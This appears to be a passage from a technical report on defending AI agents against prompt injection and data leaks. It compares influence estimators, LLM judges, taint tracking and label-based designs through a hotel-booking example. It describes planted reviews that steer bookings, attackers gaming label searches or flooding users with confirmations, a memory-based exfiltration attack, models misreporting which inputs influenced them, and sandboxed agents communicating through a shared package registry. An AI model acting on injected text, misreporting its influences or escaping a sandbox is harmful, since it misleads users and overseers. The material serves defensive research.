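Sightline learned from labels that three language models wrote after reading each prompt and output. A developer could skip the classifier and use a language model as the judge directly. Judges need no gradients, attention weights or token probabilities, so they work with closed models too. But developers use them for four tasks, and a judge that does well at one may do badly at another.

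| Job | Question in the hotel case | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Which pages will the assistant need for the booking? | The history, before the assistant acts |
| Explain | Which pages did the assistant use for this booking? | The history and the finished booking |
| Audit | Did text from the review page affect any later payment or message? | The log of the whole run |
| Approve | The reviews influenced this booking. Should it go ahead? | The flagged text, the action and the user's task |

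The RTBAS judge predicts, the introspection baseline in the label-search experiments explains, and the judges that received passages from GIF approve.

### Asking the model what it used

The simplest way to get an explanation is to ask the model that wrote the output. A prompt in *TracLLM* (2025), for example, asks for the K contexts that contributed most to an answer, in order of importance. The model has to name K contexts even if it used only one. *AttnTrace* (2025) also warns that injected text can easily manipulate the list.

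Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, checked such reports against reruns. They gave eleven frontier models general-knowledge questions, each with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it, and as non-influential if the model had not adopted it or gave the same answer at least three times without it.

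The table shows five of the models. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a model reported influential suggestions and how often it left out the others. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Reported when influential | Reported when not influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53% |
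| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest score of the eleven models. If an application used Claude Opus 5.5's reports as labels, it would leave the suggestion's label off nine out of ten answers that depended on the suggestion.

Tool outputs are closer to what an agent reads, but Zhou and colleagues tested them only on small open models. Three such models reported 73–98% of the influential tool outputs as influential, but also 34–57% of the non-influential ones. These models would therefore over-taint more than they under-taint, which is the safer mistake. The tool outputs simply stated an answer to the question, so the result may not apply to a booking that draws on several pages.

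Training improves models' judgements of which inputs mattered. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, after correcting the final line of each answer to match the reruns. Balanced accuracy rose from 49–80% to 85–90% on user suggestions, and reached 84–89% on tool outputs for the three models tested. The trained models still failed to report 6–19% of influential suggestions. Developers can set Sightline to a much lower miss rate of 1%, although the two studies define influence differently.

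The training examples also have to cover every kind of input. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions, its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 72% to 53%, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or no input at all.

An application could look for admissions in the model's reasoning instead. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, and it scored 74% there but 50% in its final answer. Without such training, reasoning is a poor guide. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that ordinary step-by-step reasoning omits about 80% of contextual influences, and that telling models someone is monitoring them makes no significant difference.

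Citations have a related weakness, because a model may write its answer first and then attach a source that seems to fit. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did not reduce the rate. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), researchers took a statement that the model Command-R+ had already cited and copied it into other documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked it at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but never cited.

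In the hotel case, a model might take the Harbour's name from the reviews but cite the travel page. The citation would be correct in the sense that the page supports the booking. An application that checks whether trusted text was enough to support the booking could accept it, but it would mislead an auditor looking for the actual source.

### Relevance is not influence

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from a model's context and looked for deletions that changed its next word. In one example, the model's most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" lowered this to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%. When asked about the deletion, the same model predicted no change.

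Two Qwen models denied the influence of 31–80% of such words, depending on the dataset, and two Gemma models denied 11–46%. The researchers also deleted words from the prompt and measured the effect on the whole response. The models denied the influence of 9–68% of the words whose deletion had a substantial effect.

People would often have given the same answers as the models. Human annotators reviewed 150 words that a model had wrongly called irrelevant and judged 87% of them superfluous to the reasoning. Two stronger outside models also largely agreed with the original judges. They all seem to have assessed whether a word should matter rather than whether it did. A better judge reading the same text would probably make the same mistake, because no one can tell from the text alone that a word like "and" changed the output.

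An application labels pages and messages rather than single words, so a mistake about the word "and" does no harm in itself. The same confusion about a whole page is more serious, because if the assistant has no good reason to let a review affect a payment, a judge may conclude that the review had no effect.

### Sorting inputs into 25 categories

Outside judges do better when the question concerns what is visible in the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, the source of the five levels of surviving content, sorts 8,119 placeholder-output pairs into 25 finer categories. These include copying, paraphrase, translation, decisions, scores and rankings, and forms of output such as program code. The researchers derived 15 categories from theory and added ten after reading 200 examples.

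Three models from different companies labelled every pair and compared reasons, as Sightline's labellers did. The researchers kept the categories that at least two models chose. The models' agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, and agreement was 0.72 on a sample that two of the researchers also labelled. Most placeholders got more than one category.

The categories feed a two-stage method called PRISM, which predicts whether attacker-controlled text can travel through a model call to a dangerous operation, such as running a command:

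1. A filter clears a placeholder only if all its categories come from a list of four: the model ignored the input, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused.
2. For every other placeholder, a model reads the program's code and decides whether the output can reach the dangerous operation.

The researchers tested PRISM on 353 pairs, each consisting of a placeholder and a dangerous operation. Human reviewers had judged 110 of these pairs to be real flows. The researchers compared PRISM with a single judge that assessed the whole path at once. The ranges cover four models.

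| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that every placeholder gets through | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| One judge for the whole path | 58.1–69.6% | 39.1–68.2% | 50.0–62.8% |
| PRISM | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% | 78.6–81.7% |

For the best-scoring model, these percentages work out to seven missed flows and 39 false alarms. The paper's error analysis gives 17 of each, which doesn't match any row of its results.

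The code check probably accounts for most of the improvement in precision. False alarms fell by 204, but the filter would clear only about 25 of the 353 pairs, because only 7% of placeholders in the full dataset had nothing but blocked categories. Recall may be higher because PRISM treats text as getting through the model call unless the labellers agree that it does not, while the single judge often predicted that it would not.

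The filter can also miss real flows because labellers saw only one recorded value for each placeholder. The reviewers asked what could happen if an attacker chose the value. For example, a model that ignores a guest's comment about breakfast may still be influenced by one written to make it run a command. Of the 30 pairs with an "ignored" category, four were real flows.

### Auditing a whole run with NeuroTaint

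An auditor's judge has much more text to search. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best language-model judges identified the step that caused an agent's failure only about 14% of the time. Shah proposes rerunning the agent many times from each step, and identifies the responsible step as the latest one at which letting the agent choose again still changes how often the run fails. This method worked on small artificial examples with known answers, but it requires tools that the auditor can safely rerun.

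NeuroTaint, the auditing tool that Cai and colleagues built, narrows the judge's task. It records the run as a graph of tool calls and gives the judge one source and one consequential call to assess at a time. The graph also covers the agent's memory. If the agent saves a note from a review on Monday and uses its notes to book a hotel on Thursday, NeuroTaint stores the review's label with the note and restores the label when the agent reads the note.

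After the run, NeuroTaint goes through the consequential calls in the log and looks for the source's content in each call's arguments, using the cheapest test first:

- It checks for a unique marker that it added to the source's text during the run.
- It measures the longest sequence of text that the source and the argument share.
- It converts both into embeddings and compares their meanings.
- It splits a long source into chunks and compares each chunk separately, so that one planted sentence does not get lost in a long page.

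If none of these finds a match, a judge compares the real history with a version in which a neutral placeholder replaces the source, and predicts whether the agent would still make the call. One example in the paper describes asking the agent again, but under the printed prompt the judge only makes this prediction. The prediction takes few tokens, 457 on average, but no one runs the agent on the altered history to check it.

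Models can be poor at predicting how an input would change their answers. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), models that work with text and images predicted what they would answer if also given a missing input. In 52 of 64 comparisons using reworded prompts, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. A judge with the same tendency would too often conclude that the agent would have made the call anyway, and miss the source's influence.

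### What NeuroTaint found on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, TaintBench, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. Half of the 400 scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a consequential call. The table groups the scenarios by family and compares NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, the agent framework by Costa and colleagues.

| Scenario family | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
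|---|---|---|---|
| *Flow present* | | | |
| Copied words or markers | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| A short passage in a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Repeated paraphrasing | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other flows | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| *No flow* | | | |
| Source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model already knew the content | 6 | 1 | 3 |
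| Other controls | 180 | 1 | 94 |

NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%, against 50.5% and 54.0% for the baseline. It did better on decisions than on repeated paraphrasing, which is surprising if implicit influence is harder to detect. But in the example that Cai and colleagues describe, the planted text openly orders the agent to send its results to an outside address, so a judge only has to notice the order. The benchmark has no case like a booking that went ahead because a complaint was *missing*.

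The row for shared topics is the most worrying. NeuroTaint flagged all 14 of these scenarios, so it could not distinguish using a source from writing about the same subject. These scenarios made up only 7% of the controls, but an agent that searches for hotels and then books one will produce them constantly, so NeuroTaint's precision could be much lower for that agent.

Its precision on the other controls may also be overstated. Cai and colleagues set the threshold for similar meaning at 0.60 for ordinary comparisons and 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If they applied the stricter setting to scenarios they knew to be harmless, the detector's threshold depended on the correct answer.

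### Is FIDES a fair baseline?

The comparison is a poor test of conservative propagation, which gives each output the label of the whole history. Such a system should catch every flow within a session and raise many false alarms, but the baseline missed 92 of the 200 flows, including six of the 15 in which the agent copied an exact marker. On four of the frameworks it never flagged anything, which accounts for 40 of the misses.

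Flagging all 400 scenarios would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, while the baseline's F1 was 52.2%. Leaving out the four silent frameworks raises the baseline's F1 only to 57.8%, compared with 92.7% for NeuroTaint, so those frameworks do not explain the whole gap.

FIDES also works at a different stage from NeuroTaint. It labels data and applies a policy before a tool runs, while NeuroTaint examines a finished log and can store labels between sessions. On two existing benchmarks for detecting unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same, both with an F1 of 76.0% on a subset of ToolEmu and over 99% on InjecAgent. The TaintBench results do show that NeuroTaint provides more specific evidence than the order in which tools ran, but a fair comparison with FIDES would have to use the original system and measure blocked attacks and completed tasks.

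### A judge for the flagged flows

Cai and colleagues then gave NeuroTaint's 203 flagged flows to a judge that decided whether to block each action. The judge was instructed to take the flow as given and consider only the harm.

| Judge | Real flows blocked, of 187 flagged | False alarms left, of 16 | F1 over all 400 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187 | 16 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 126 | 0 | 77.3% |
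| GPT-4.1 | 169 | 1 | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 1 | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 179 | 0 | 94.5% |

Every judge removed nearly all the false alarms, but only Claude Opus 4.6 improved the overall score. Even with that judge, 21 real flows got through. The judge released eight of these, and NeuroTaint, the detector, had missed the other 13, which a judge at this stage cannot recover.

Two features of the test make the results hard to interpret. The test counts a judge as wrong when it allows a real but harmless flow, because TaintBench labels influence and not harm. The judge also received the scenario's identifier and family, so it may have been able to tell when a case was a control. That the judge removed the false alarms about shared topics is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise such false alarms in an ordinary log.

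### FlowSeal: tracking in code, with a model at the exit

A judge has a more limited role in FlowSeal, which Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. FlowSeal protects private records from outsiders who question a personal agent. Ordinary code tracks which private records the agent has read, treats everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly derived from them, and intercepts every call that would write or share data. It allows calls to trusted recipients and blocks calls to blacklisted ones.

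For any other recipient, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation. It answers "safe" or "blocked". If the answer is "safe", FlowSeal releases the original text, so in this report's terms it relabels the text without regenerating it.

Keeping the conversation out matters because the attackers in this study disguise their requests. In one attack, an outsider fills a shared page with true and false claims about someone's health and asks the agent to delete the errors. The agent writes nothing private, but the claims it leaves on the page reveal which ones are true. This attack extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent whose prompt contained a strict consent procedure, and 2.3% from an agent with FlowSeal.

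Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers. The leak figures come from an attack that disguises the request as work on a shared document.

| Checker | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row shows conservative propagation without a judge. It completed no tasks because every recipient in the test was unknown and the simulated data owners never answered requests for permission. The judge therefore made the system usable while adding almost no leaks. Differences of about one percentage point are probably noise, since a system that blocks everything should not leak more than a working checker.

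In tests where the data owner would have agreed to share the requested records, FlowSeal delivered them in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61–86% for four other defences, partly because the agent asked for consent less often. Shim and colleagues report that the checker sometimes misses paraphrased secrets and sometimes blocks harmless text that mentions a protected record by name. They exclude prompt injection from their threat model.

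The checker can compare only the texts it receives. Suppose again that the assistant books the Harbour unless a secret memo lists it as under investigation. The booking repeats nothing from the memo, and the rule connecting them appears only in the conversation, which the checker does not receive. It would probably answer "safe", even though the booking would reveal that the Harbour was not on the list.

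## What security remains when the influence estimate is wrong?

FlowSeal releases approved text exactly as the agent wrote it, so if its checker misses a paraphrased secret, the secret leaks. An application that discarded the text and generated it again from only permitted inputs would not leak the secret, even if the checker made the same mistake. The harm from an error therefore depends heavily on how the application uses the estimator's output.

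Suppose an attacker's review makes the assistant book the Grand, but the estimator wrongly marks the review as having no influence. If the system only relabels the output, the booking gets a trusted label and goes through. If the system regenerates the output, the assistant runs again without the review and books the Harbour.

An attacker therefore wants the estimator to overlook the planted review if the system only relabels the output. But if the system regenerates the output, the attacker wants the estimator to detect the review's influence, because overlooking it would hide the attacker's instruction from the model.

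Regeneration can still produce a bad result. Suppose the user wants the booking made only if guests say the lift works. If the estimator drops the reviews, a careless assistant will book without checking. That isn't what the user asked for, but the booking still counts as trusted because no stranger's text went into it, and the label describes only where an output came from.

### Four premises behind regeneration

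Siddiqui and colleagues accept that their label search can make mistakes and that a malicious document can mislead it. They argue that the returned output is safe anyway, because the system controls what the final run reads. Zhong and colleagues make the same argument for the screeners in RTBAS. It rests on four premises:

- Every input has the correct label.
- The final run reads only inputs whose labels are at or below the output's label.
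- Tools preserve labels when data passes through them.
- No leftover state carries information from the excluded inputs into the final run.

None of these depends on the estimator's accuracy, but each can fail in practice.

Label correctness is the hardest thing to check. Siddiqui and colleagues label only the documents and include the unlabelled prompt in every run, so if a user pastes a stranger's email into the prompt, an instruction in that email survives regeneration. RTBAS also labels user messages, but this did not help in the AgentDojo case where text labelled as trusted contained a possible injection. Zhong and colleagues also assume that an attacker can change the data a tool reads, as any outsider could, but cannot alter the tool itself. A compromised tool could return malicious text with a trusted label.

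Complete redaction has to cover copies as well as originals, so any plan the assistant wrote after reading a review needs the review's label too.

Removing the hidden text can also leak information. RTBAS replaces each hidden region with a placeholder, so the model can see how many regions were hidden. Suppose the assistant runs an extra search whenever a secret memo names the Harbour, and the search result gets a secret label. That search adds a placeholder to the redacted history, and a public message written from that history could depend on the number of placeholders. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the context as an unordered set and deleting documents from it.

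Their design has a different weak point if the retriever returns only the ten best matches. Someone who publishes ten well-targeted reviews can push the travel page out of the list, and deleting the reviews afterwards does not bring it back. The final run would read only permitted documents, but the attacker would have influenced which ones were available. A separate retrieval from only the permitted documents prevents this.

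Data can lose its label when it passes through a tool. For example, an assistant can email a private memo to the user and then read it back as public. Untrusted data can likewise come back labelled as trusted. To prevent this in their AgentDojo tests, Zhong and colleagues required a trusted label for tools that write to places the agent later trusts. A developer has to apply such a rule to every tool that stores data, including calendars and shared drives.

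*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack caused by leftover state. A vulnerability in ChatGPT's macOS app let instructions in an untrusted document or website enter the "Memories" feature. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, inside the address of an invisible image. Regenerating one answer would not have removed the instructions, because the next conversation would have loaded them from memory as if they were the user's preferences.

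State can also survive in less obvious places. In an incident at OpenAI, agents in separately sandboxed evaluation runs communicated through a shared package registry, a service meant for downloading software.

Even reusing stored results to save computation can break this premise, because a transformer's results for one document also depend on the text before it. The label search avoids the problem if the most permissive documents come first in the prompt. If the reviews came first, reusing the stored results for the travel page would carry information from the reviews into a run that was supposed to exclude them.

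### The excluded inputs still help choose the label

A further gap remains even when all four premises hold. The final run reads only what the chosen label permits, but the search or screener read everything to choose that label.

Suppose the context contains three sources:

| Source | Label | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Travel page | Trusted, public | Recommends the Harbour |
| Internal notice | Trusted, secret | The Harbour has closed for repairs |
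| Review by an attacker | Untrusted, public | The Harbour has reopened early |

The assistant reads the notice and does not book when the review is absent. Adding the review makes it treat the hotel as reopened, so it books the Harbour. The label search then tests what supports this booking.

If the search drops the review, the notice makes the booking unlikely, so that label fails. If it drops the notice, the travel page and the review support the booking, so that label passes. The search continues downwards and finds that the travel page alone is enough to support the booking. The application regenerates the booking from the travel page and labels it trusted and public.

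The final run's input did not contain the attacker's text, as the safety argument guarantees. The attacker still caused a trusted booking at a closed hotel, because the review led the search to omit the notice. The same could happen in RTBAS if a malicious review caused the screener to mark the notice as irrelevant.

If the only labels were "trusted" and "untrusted", an attacker could not hide the notice this way, because every trusted document stays in the context. The attacker might still get the application to hide all the untrusted text, including an honest guest's warning about the lift.

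Mutual information puts a limit on this channel. Let V be everything an observer may see anyway, S the excluded inputs, L′ the chosen label and y′ the regenerated output. Then

I(S; L′, y′ | V) = I(S; L′ | V) + I(S; y′ | L′, V).

The last term is zero, because once the label is fixed, the model makes y′ from inputs in V and fresh randomness. If the observer may not see an output with that label, there is no y′ to observe. The other term cannot exceed the entropy of the label, which is at most log₂ k for k possible labels. So

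I(S; L′, y′ | V) ≤ log₂ k.

This is one bit per step for two labels and two bits for four. In the four-label case, someone who sees only public outputs learns slightly less, because they see a trusted output, an untrusted output or nothing, and three outcomes carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. For integrity, S is the untrusted text, and the same formula limits how much of it can affect the trusted result through the label.

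The limit grows with the number of steps. A random nine-digit number contains about 30 bits, so an attacker would need at least 15 steps to extract it at two bits per step. The attacker would also have to make each label depend on a different part of the number, which is unlikely to happen in ordinary use. An automatic retry loop would make the attack easier by providing more steps.

Finer labels widen the channel: if each of 14 documents has its own label, one step can reveal up to 14 bits. For integrity, the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage, since a single bit was enough to book the closed hotel.

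### Older systems with changing labels

Security researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In a flow-sensitive system, a variable's label can change when the program stores new data in it. In a floating-label system, the running program's label rises as it reads more restricted data. In both systems, the label depends on what the program did, so it can reveal something about the data that influenced the program's behavior.

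Garby and colleagues describe several earlier responses. Some systems put labels on the labels themselves. Others follow no-high-upgrade, a rule that stops a program when it tries to change public data because of a secret. Garby and colleagues credit this rule to Austin and Flanagan.

LLMbda, Garby and colleagues' small language for agents, applies this rule to conversations. In one example, a program prompts the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then prompts the model to set x to true. Finally, it prompts the model for the value of x.

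LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message. Allowing the message and then raising the conversation's label to "secret" would leave the same gap as in CaMeL, because the conversation would stay public whenever the secret was false.

When a program calculates a label for a value, LLMbda joins that label with the label of the data used to calculate it. If a label search reads the reviews and returns "trusted", that answer is itself untrusted because the reviews influenced it. The value therefore gets the label "untrusted", as it would under conservative propagation.

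A program can't avoid this rule by clearing the conversation and regenerating the output, because the new conversation begins with the label of whatever led the program to that point. If the program uses the search's result to choose which documents to include, the new conversation is untrusted from the start. To get a more permissive label, the program has to endorse that result explicitly.

### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

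The main theorem establishes *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference* for every LLMbda program, including programs that run code written by a model. Two runs that differ only in hidden inputs must have compatible probabilities for their visible results. Hidden inputs may still affect whether a run finishes, and a run that a policy check blocks counts as unfinished.

Two runs are compatible if some set of probabilities, adding up to no more than 100%, gives every result at least as high a probability as each run does. In the table, run A has one review page in its context, and runs B and C have different ones.

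| Run | Books | Declines | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| C | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Runs A and B are compatible, because the missing 30% in run B could all have been refusals to book. Runs A and C are incompatible, because together they require 60% for booking and 50% for declining, which is more than 100%.

The theorem also limits the statistical distance between two runs' results to at most the average of the runs' probabilities of not finishing, which is 15 percentage points for A and B. If both runs always finish, each result must have the same probability in both.

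To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that skips a computation as soon as its label becomes hidden and returns a dummy value. They show that this version gives each visible result at least as much probability as the original does, and that its probabilities don't depend on the hidden inputs. It therefore provides the common upper limit for both runs.

For regeneration, the guarantee depends on how the application chose the label:

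- If the application fixed the label without using the excluded inputs, noninterference holds, provided that the four premises hold. For a final run that always finishes, the output probabilities are exactly the same for every possible excluded text.
- If a search or screener read the excluded inputs, noninterference can fail. The output is still independent of those inputs once the label is known, and the log₂ k limit applies to the choice of label.

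A second theorem shows that a program endorsing untrusted data loses part of the integrity guarantee but keeps the confidentiality guarantee, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. This suggests a compromise in which the search chooses only the integrity label and the application propagates confidentiality labels conservatively. In the closed-hotel example, the attacker's review would then be unable to get the secret notice removed from the context.

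A developer can also limit what a program may endorse. Garby and colleagues describe endorsement that accepts only values from a fixed list of n, so each endorsement lets through at most log₂ n bits of an attacker's choice, though they leave a formal proof of this limit to future work. A list of permitted labels would fit this pattern.

They also describe a stricter version that marks every endorsed value and prevents the endorsement of anything that depends on a marked value. If a label search rereads the agent's history, its answers after the first permissive label would depend on a marked output, so the program could not endorse them.

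They built an agent in LLMbda that may endorse data in the plans it writes, and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, successful runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with Qwen3.7-plus, and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The samples are small, but a drop is expected because some of the tasks require a payment based on an untrusted file, which is impossible without endorsement.

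### Fixing the label in advance

The most reliable way to close the label-choice channel is to take the label from the tool policy before reading any restricted text. Skipping the search when the required label is known, as Siddiqui and colleagues advise, therefore improves security as well as saving model runs.

The reviews can also influence whether a trusted run happens at all. This occurs if the application first runs the model on all the inputs and starts a trusted run only when the result is a booking. The application can remove this influence by performing the trusted run at every step, whatever the other run produces, as secure multi-execution does for ordinary programs.

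Siddiqui and colleagues also suggest using their search in reverse, by fixing the target label and measuring the loss in utility. A user who is allowed to see all the documents could then get a warning that the trusted version omits something important. The application must not send that warning to anyone else, because the warning depends on the excluded text.

A fixed label does not suit every task. A trusted run can't read reviews, so if the user wants a booking based on them, someone has to approve their influence. When an application can't fix the label, it can still use fewer labels and limit how many outputs it releases in one session.

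### How misses add up when only the label changes

Under relabelling only, security does depend on the estimator's accuracy, and a low miss rate for one flow can become a high one for a whole task. If the estimator misses each flow with probability α, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n flows is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

At a miss rate of 1%, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, for 20 flows.

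| Miss rate per flow | 5 flows | 20 flows | 100 flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because similar calls tend to fail together. The expected number of misses in 20 flows is 0.2 whether or not they are independent. But the chance of at least one miss could be as low as 1%, if all 20 flows always fail together, or as high as 20%, if no two ever fail together.

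A single miss also has lasting effects. If a note based on an untrusted review is wrongly labelled trusted, later outputs based on that note can inherit the trusted label even if the estimator makes no further mistakes. Across a chain of ten outputs, the estimator has to preserve the untrusted label at every link. With a 1% miss rate and independent errors, that label survives the whole chain about 90% of the time.

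To keep the chance of any miss in 20 independent flows at 1%, a developer would need a miss rate of about 0.05% per flow. Under the calibration method that Xu and colleagues use for Sightline, the developer would need labelled calls from at least 1,999 projects before the tool could remove any labels. The tool would also presumably remove far fewer labels than at a miss rate of 1% per flow.

When the estimator misses the injected text, the label of another untrusted input may still block the attack. This could happen in Xu and colleagues' AgentDojo test when they treated every tool output as untrusted. When they treated only the injected outputs as untrusted, AT2, GIF and leave-one-out removal let through an average of 0.3 to 1.0 of the 34 attack calls, while Sightline still let none through.

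### Why calibration does not bind an attacker

An attacker who chooses the text has no reason to make it resemble Sightline's calibration calls, so the promised miss rate does not apply.

Suppose the estimator always misses inputs written in one particular style, and that style accounts for 1% of the influential inputs in ordinary programs. Calibration would correctly give a miss rate of 1%, but an attacker who always wrote in that style would evade the estimator every time. More ordinary examples would make the 1% figure more precise, but the attacker would still evade the estimator. Examples of known attacks would help only against similar attacks.

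The problem applies to any estimator whose output an attacker's text can affect, including judges, gradients and attention classifiers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly evaded defences that rely on a model's behaviour, without much more effort.

Regenerating the output protects against a wrong influence estimate much better than lowering the average miss rate does. With two labels, an attacker who fools the estimator can affect whether the trusted version replaces the original, but cannot write anything into the trusted version.

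### Forcing the label upwards

An attacker may also want the estimator to report too much influence. For example, gossip from a review can keep the label search from finding a better label. Noninterference does not protect against this, because a blocked output neither reveals nor changes anything the policy protects.

The worst result is usually the same as under conservative propagation, where any untrusted page in the context blocks the booking. The attacker removes the benefit of the permissive method, but the application still has to perform the extra model runs.

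When RTBAS blocks a call, however, it asks the user whether to allow it. An attacker could plant distracting text in many pages so that RTBAS keeps asking the user to confirm harmless actions, and then attempt a harmful one when the user has stopped reading the requests. The user could then approve an unauthorised payment even though RTBAS labelled everything correctly.

People are a known weak point in such systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents, two of which exploited human mistakes as well as missing information-flow controls. A confirmation request would be more useful if it showed the user which input influenced the output and what it changed, for example that the hotel's name came from an outside review.

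Fixing the label in advance also helps against this kind of attack. Distracting text can't change the label, and a trusted run never reads that text, so the application can book the Harbour without asking for confirmation. Only actions that need untrusted text would still require confirmation.

### Designs, errors and consequences

The table assumes correct labels, complete redaction, tools that preserve labels and no leftover state. An underestimate omits an actual influence, and an overestimate includes one that did not exist.

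| Design | Effect of an underestimate | Effect of an overestimate | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative propagation | Cannot occur, as there is no estimator | Every untrusted input counts as an influence, so harmless work stops | Block work by planting any untrusted text |
| Relabelling only | An output shaped by the attacker gets a trusted label | An unnecessary block or confirmation | Write text that the estimator overlooks, or force confirmations |
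| Regeneration after a search or screener | The new output may lack information it needed | An unnecessary block or confirmation | Influence the choice of label, by up to log₂ k bits per step, or force confirmations |
| Regeneration with only the integrity label chosen | The new output may lack untrusted information it needed | An unnecessary block or confirmation | Influence whether the application uses untrusted text, or force confirmations |
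| Regeneration with a label fixed in advance | Cannot occur, as there is no estimator | Cannot occur, but tasks that need excluded text fail or need approval | Nothing through the excluded text, if retrieval also uses only permitted documents |

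## Is it better to keep untrusted text away from the model?

An injected instruction cannot affect a trusted run that never reads it. Some agents therefore keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the actions, from the start of a task. That model's output then gets a trusted label under the ordinary conservative rule, so nobody has to estimate which inputs influenced it.

### Hidden variables and plans written in advance

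FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, uses variables to hide data from the model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, the application stores the data under a name such as `#reviews_0` and puts only the name in the conversation. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. Everything else stays visible, so the model might see an email's sender but not its body.

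If the task needs something from the hidden text, the model can query a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools. The answer goes into another variable. The model can also read a variable into its context, but the context then takes on that variable's label.

CaMeL fixes the plan before any tool runs. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls a quarantined model to extract values from untrusted text. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, which the interpreter checks before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this with a small example, in which an agent sends a meeting reminder to an address it found in an untrusted email. The address stays untrusted, but the subject and body stay trusted because they come from the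 plan.

*SPA* checks the labels before the plan runs. Its planning language has only six kinds of step, including tool calls, branches and loops, so a checker can trace every possible flow. If a branch depends on untrusted data, the checker treats every step inside it as untrusted. If any tool call would violate its policy, the system rejects the whole plan, and the planner does not get a second attempt.

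CaMeL and SPA therefore make it possible again to trace data through the code, as in the hotel example, where anyone could read which variable went into `book(hotel)`. The quarantined model still mixes everything it reads, but readers can see from the surrounding program where its answers go.

### The hotel booking with hidden reviews

In FIDES, the assistant reads the company travel page as usual but sees only the variable name `#reviews_0` in place of the review page, so an instruction in a review to book the Grand has no effect. The assistant calls the booking tool with the Harbour's name, and FIDES allows the booking because both the call and the name come from trusted text.

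Permissive propagation with regeneration produces the same booking but takes more steps. After the assistant reads the reviews on its first run, the application needs two more runs and an estimator that an attacker can try to influence.

The longer route has the advantage that the model reads the reviews in the first run, which may reveal that the Harbour has closed if a review mentions it. In FIDES, the assistant has to decide whether to consult the reviews without having seen their contents. One of the AgentDojo banking tasks asks the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looks suspicious. Costa and colleagues found that the agent sometimes judged by the amount alone and changed the password without opening the hidden descriptions. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

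Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Their classification, converted into counts, puts 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in this group. In 51 of those, a quarantined model has to process some text, for example to summarise emails before the agent sends the summary to a colleague. Hiding untrusted text suits all 77 tasks. In the other 20, the right next step depends on what the agent reads.

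### When the next step depends on the page

Consider three versions of the task in which untrusted text has to matter:

- *Yes or no:* book the Harbour only if guests say its lift works.
- *A name:* book whichever hotel the guests recommend.
- *Instructions:* follow the registration steps on a conference's public website.

| Design | Yes or no | A name | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
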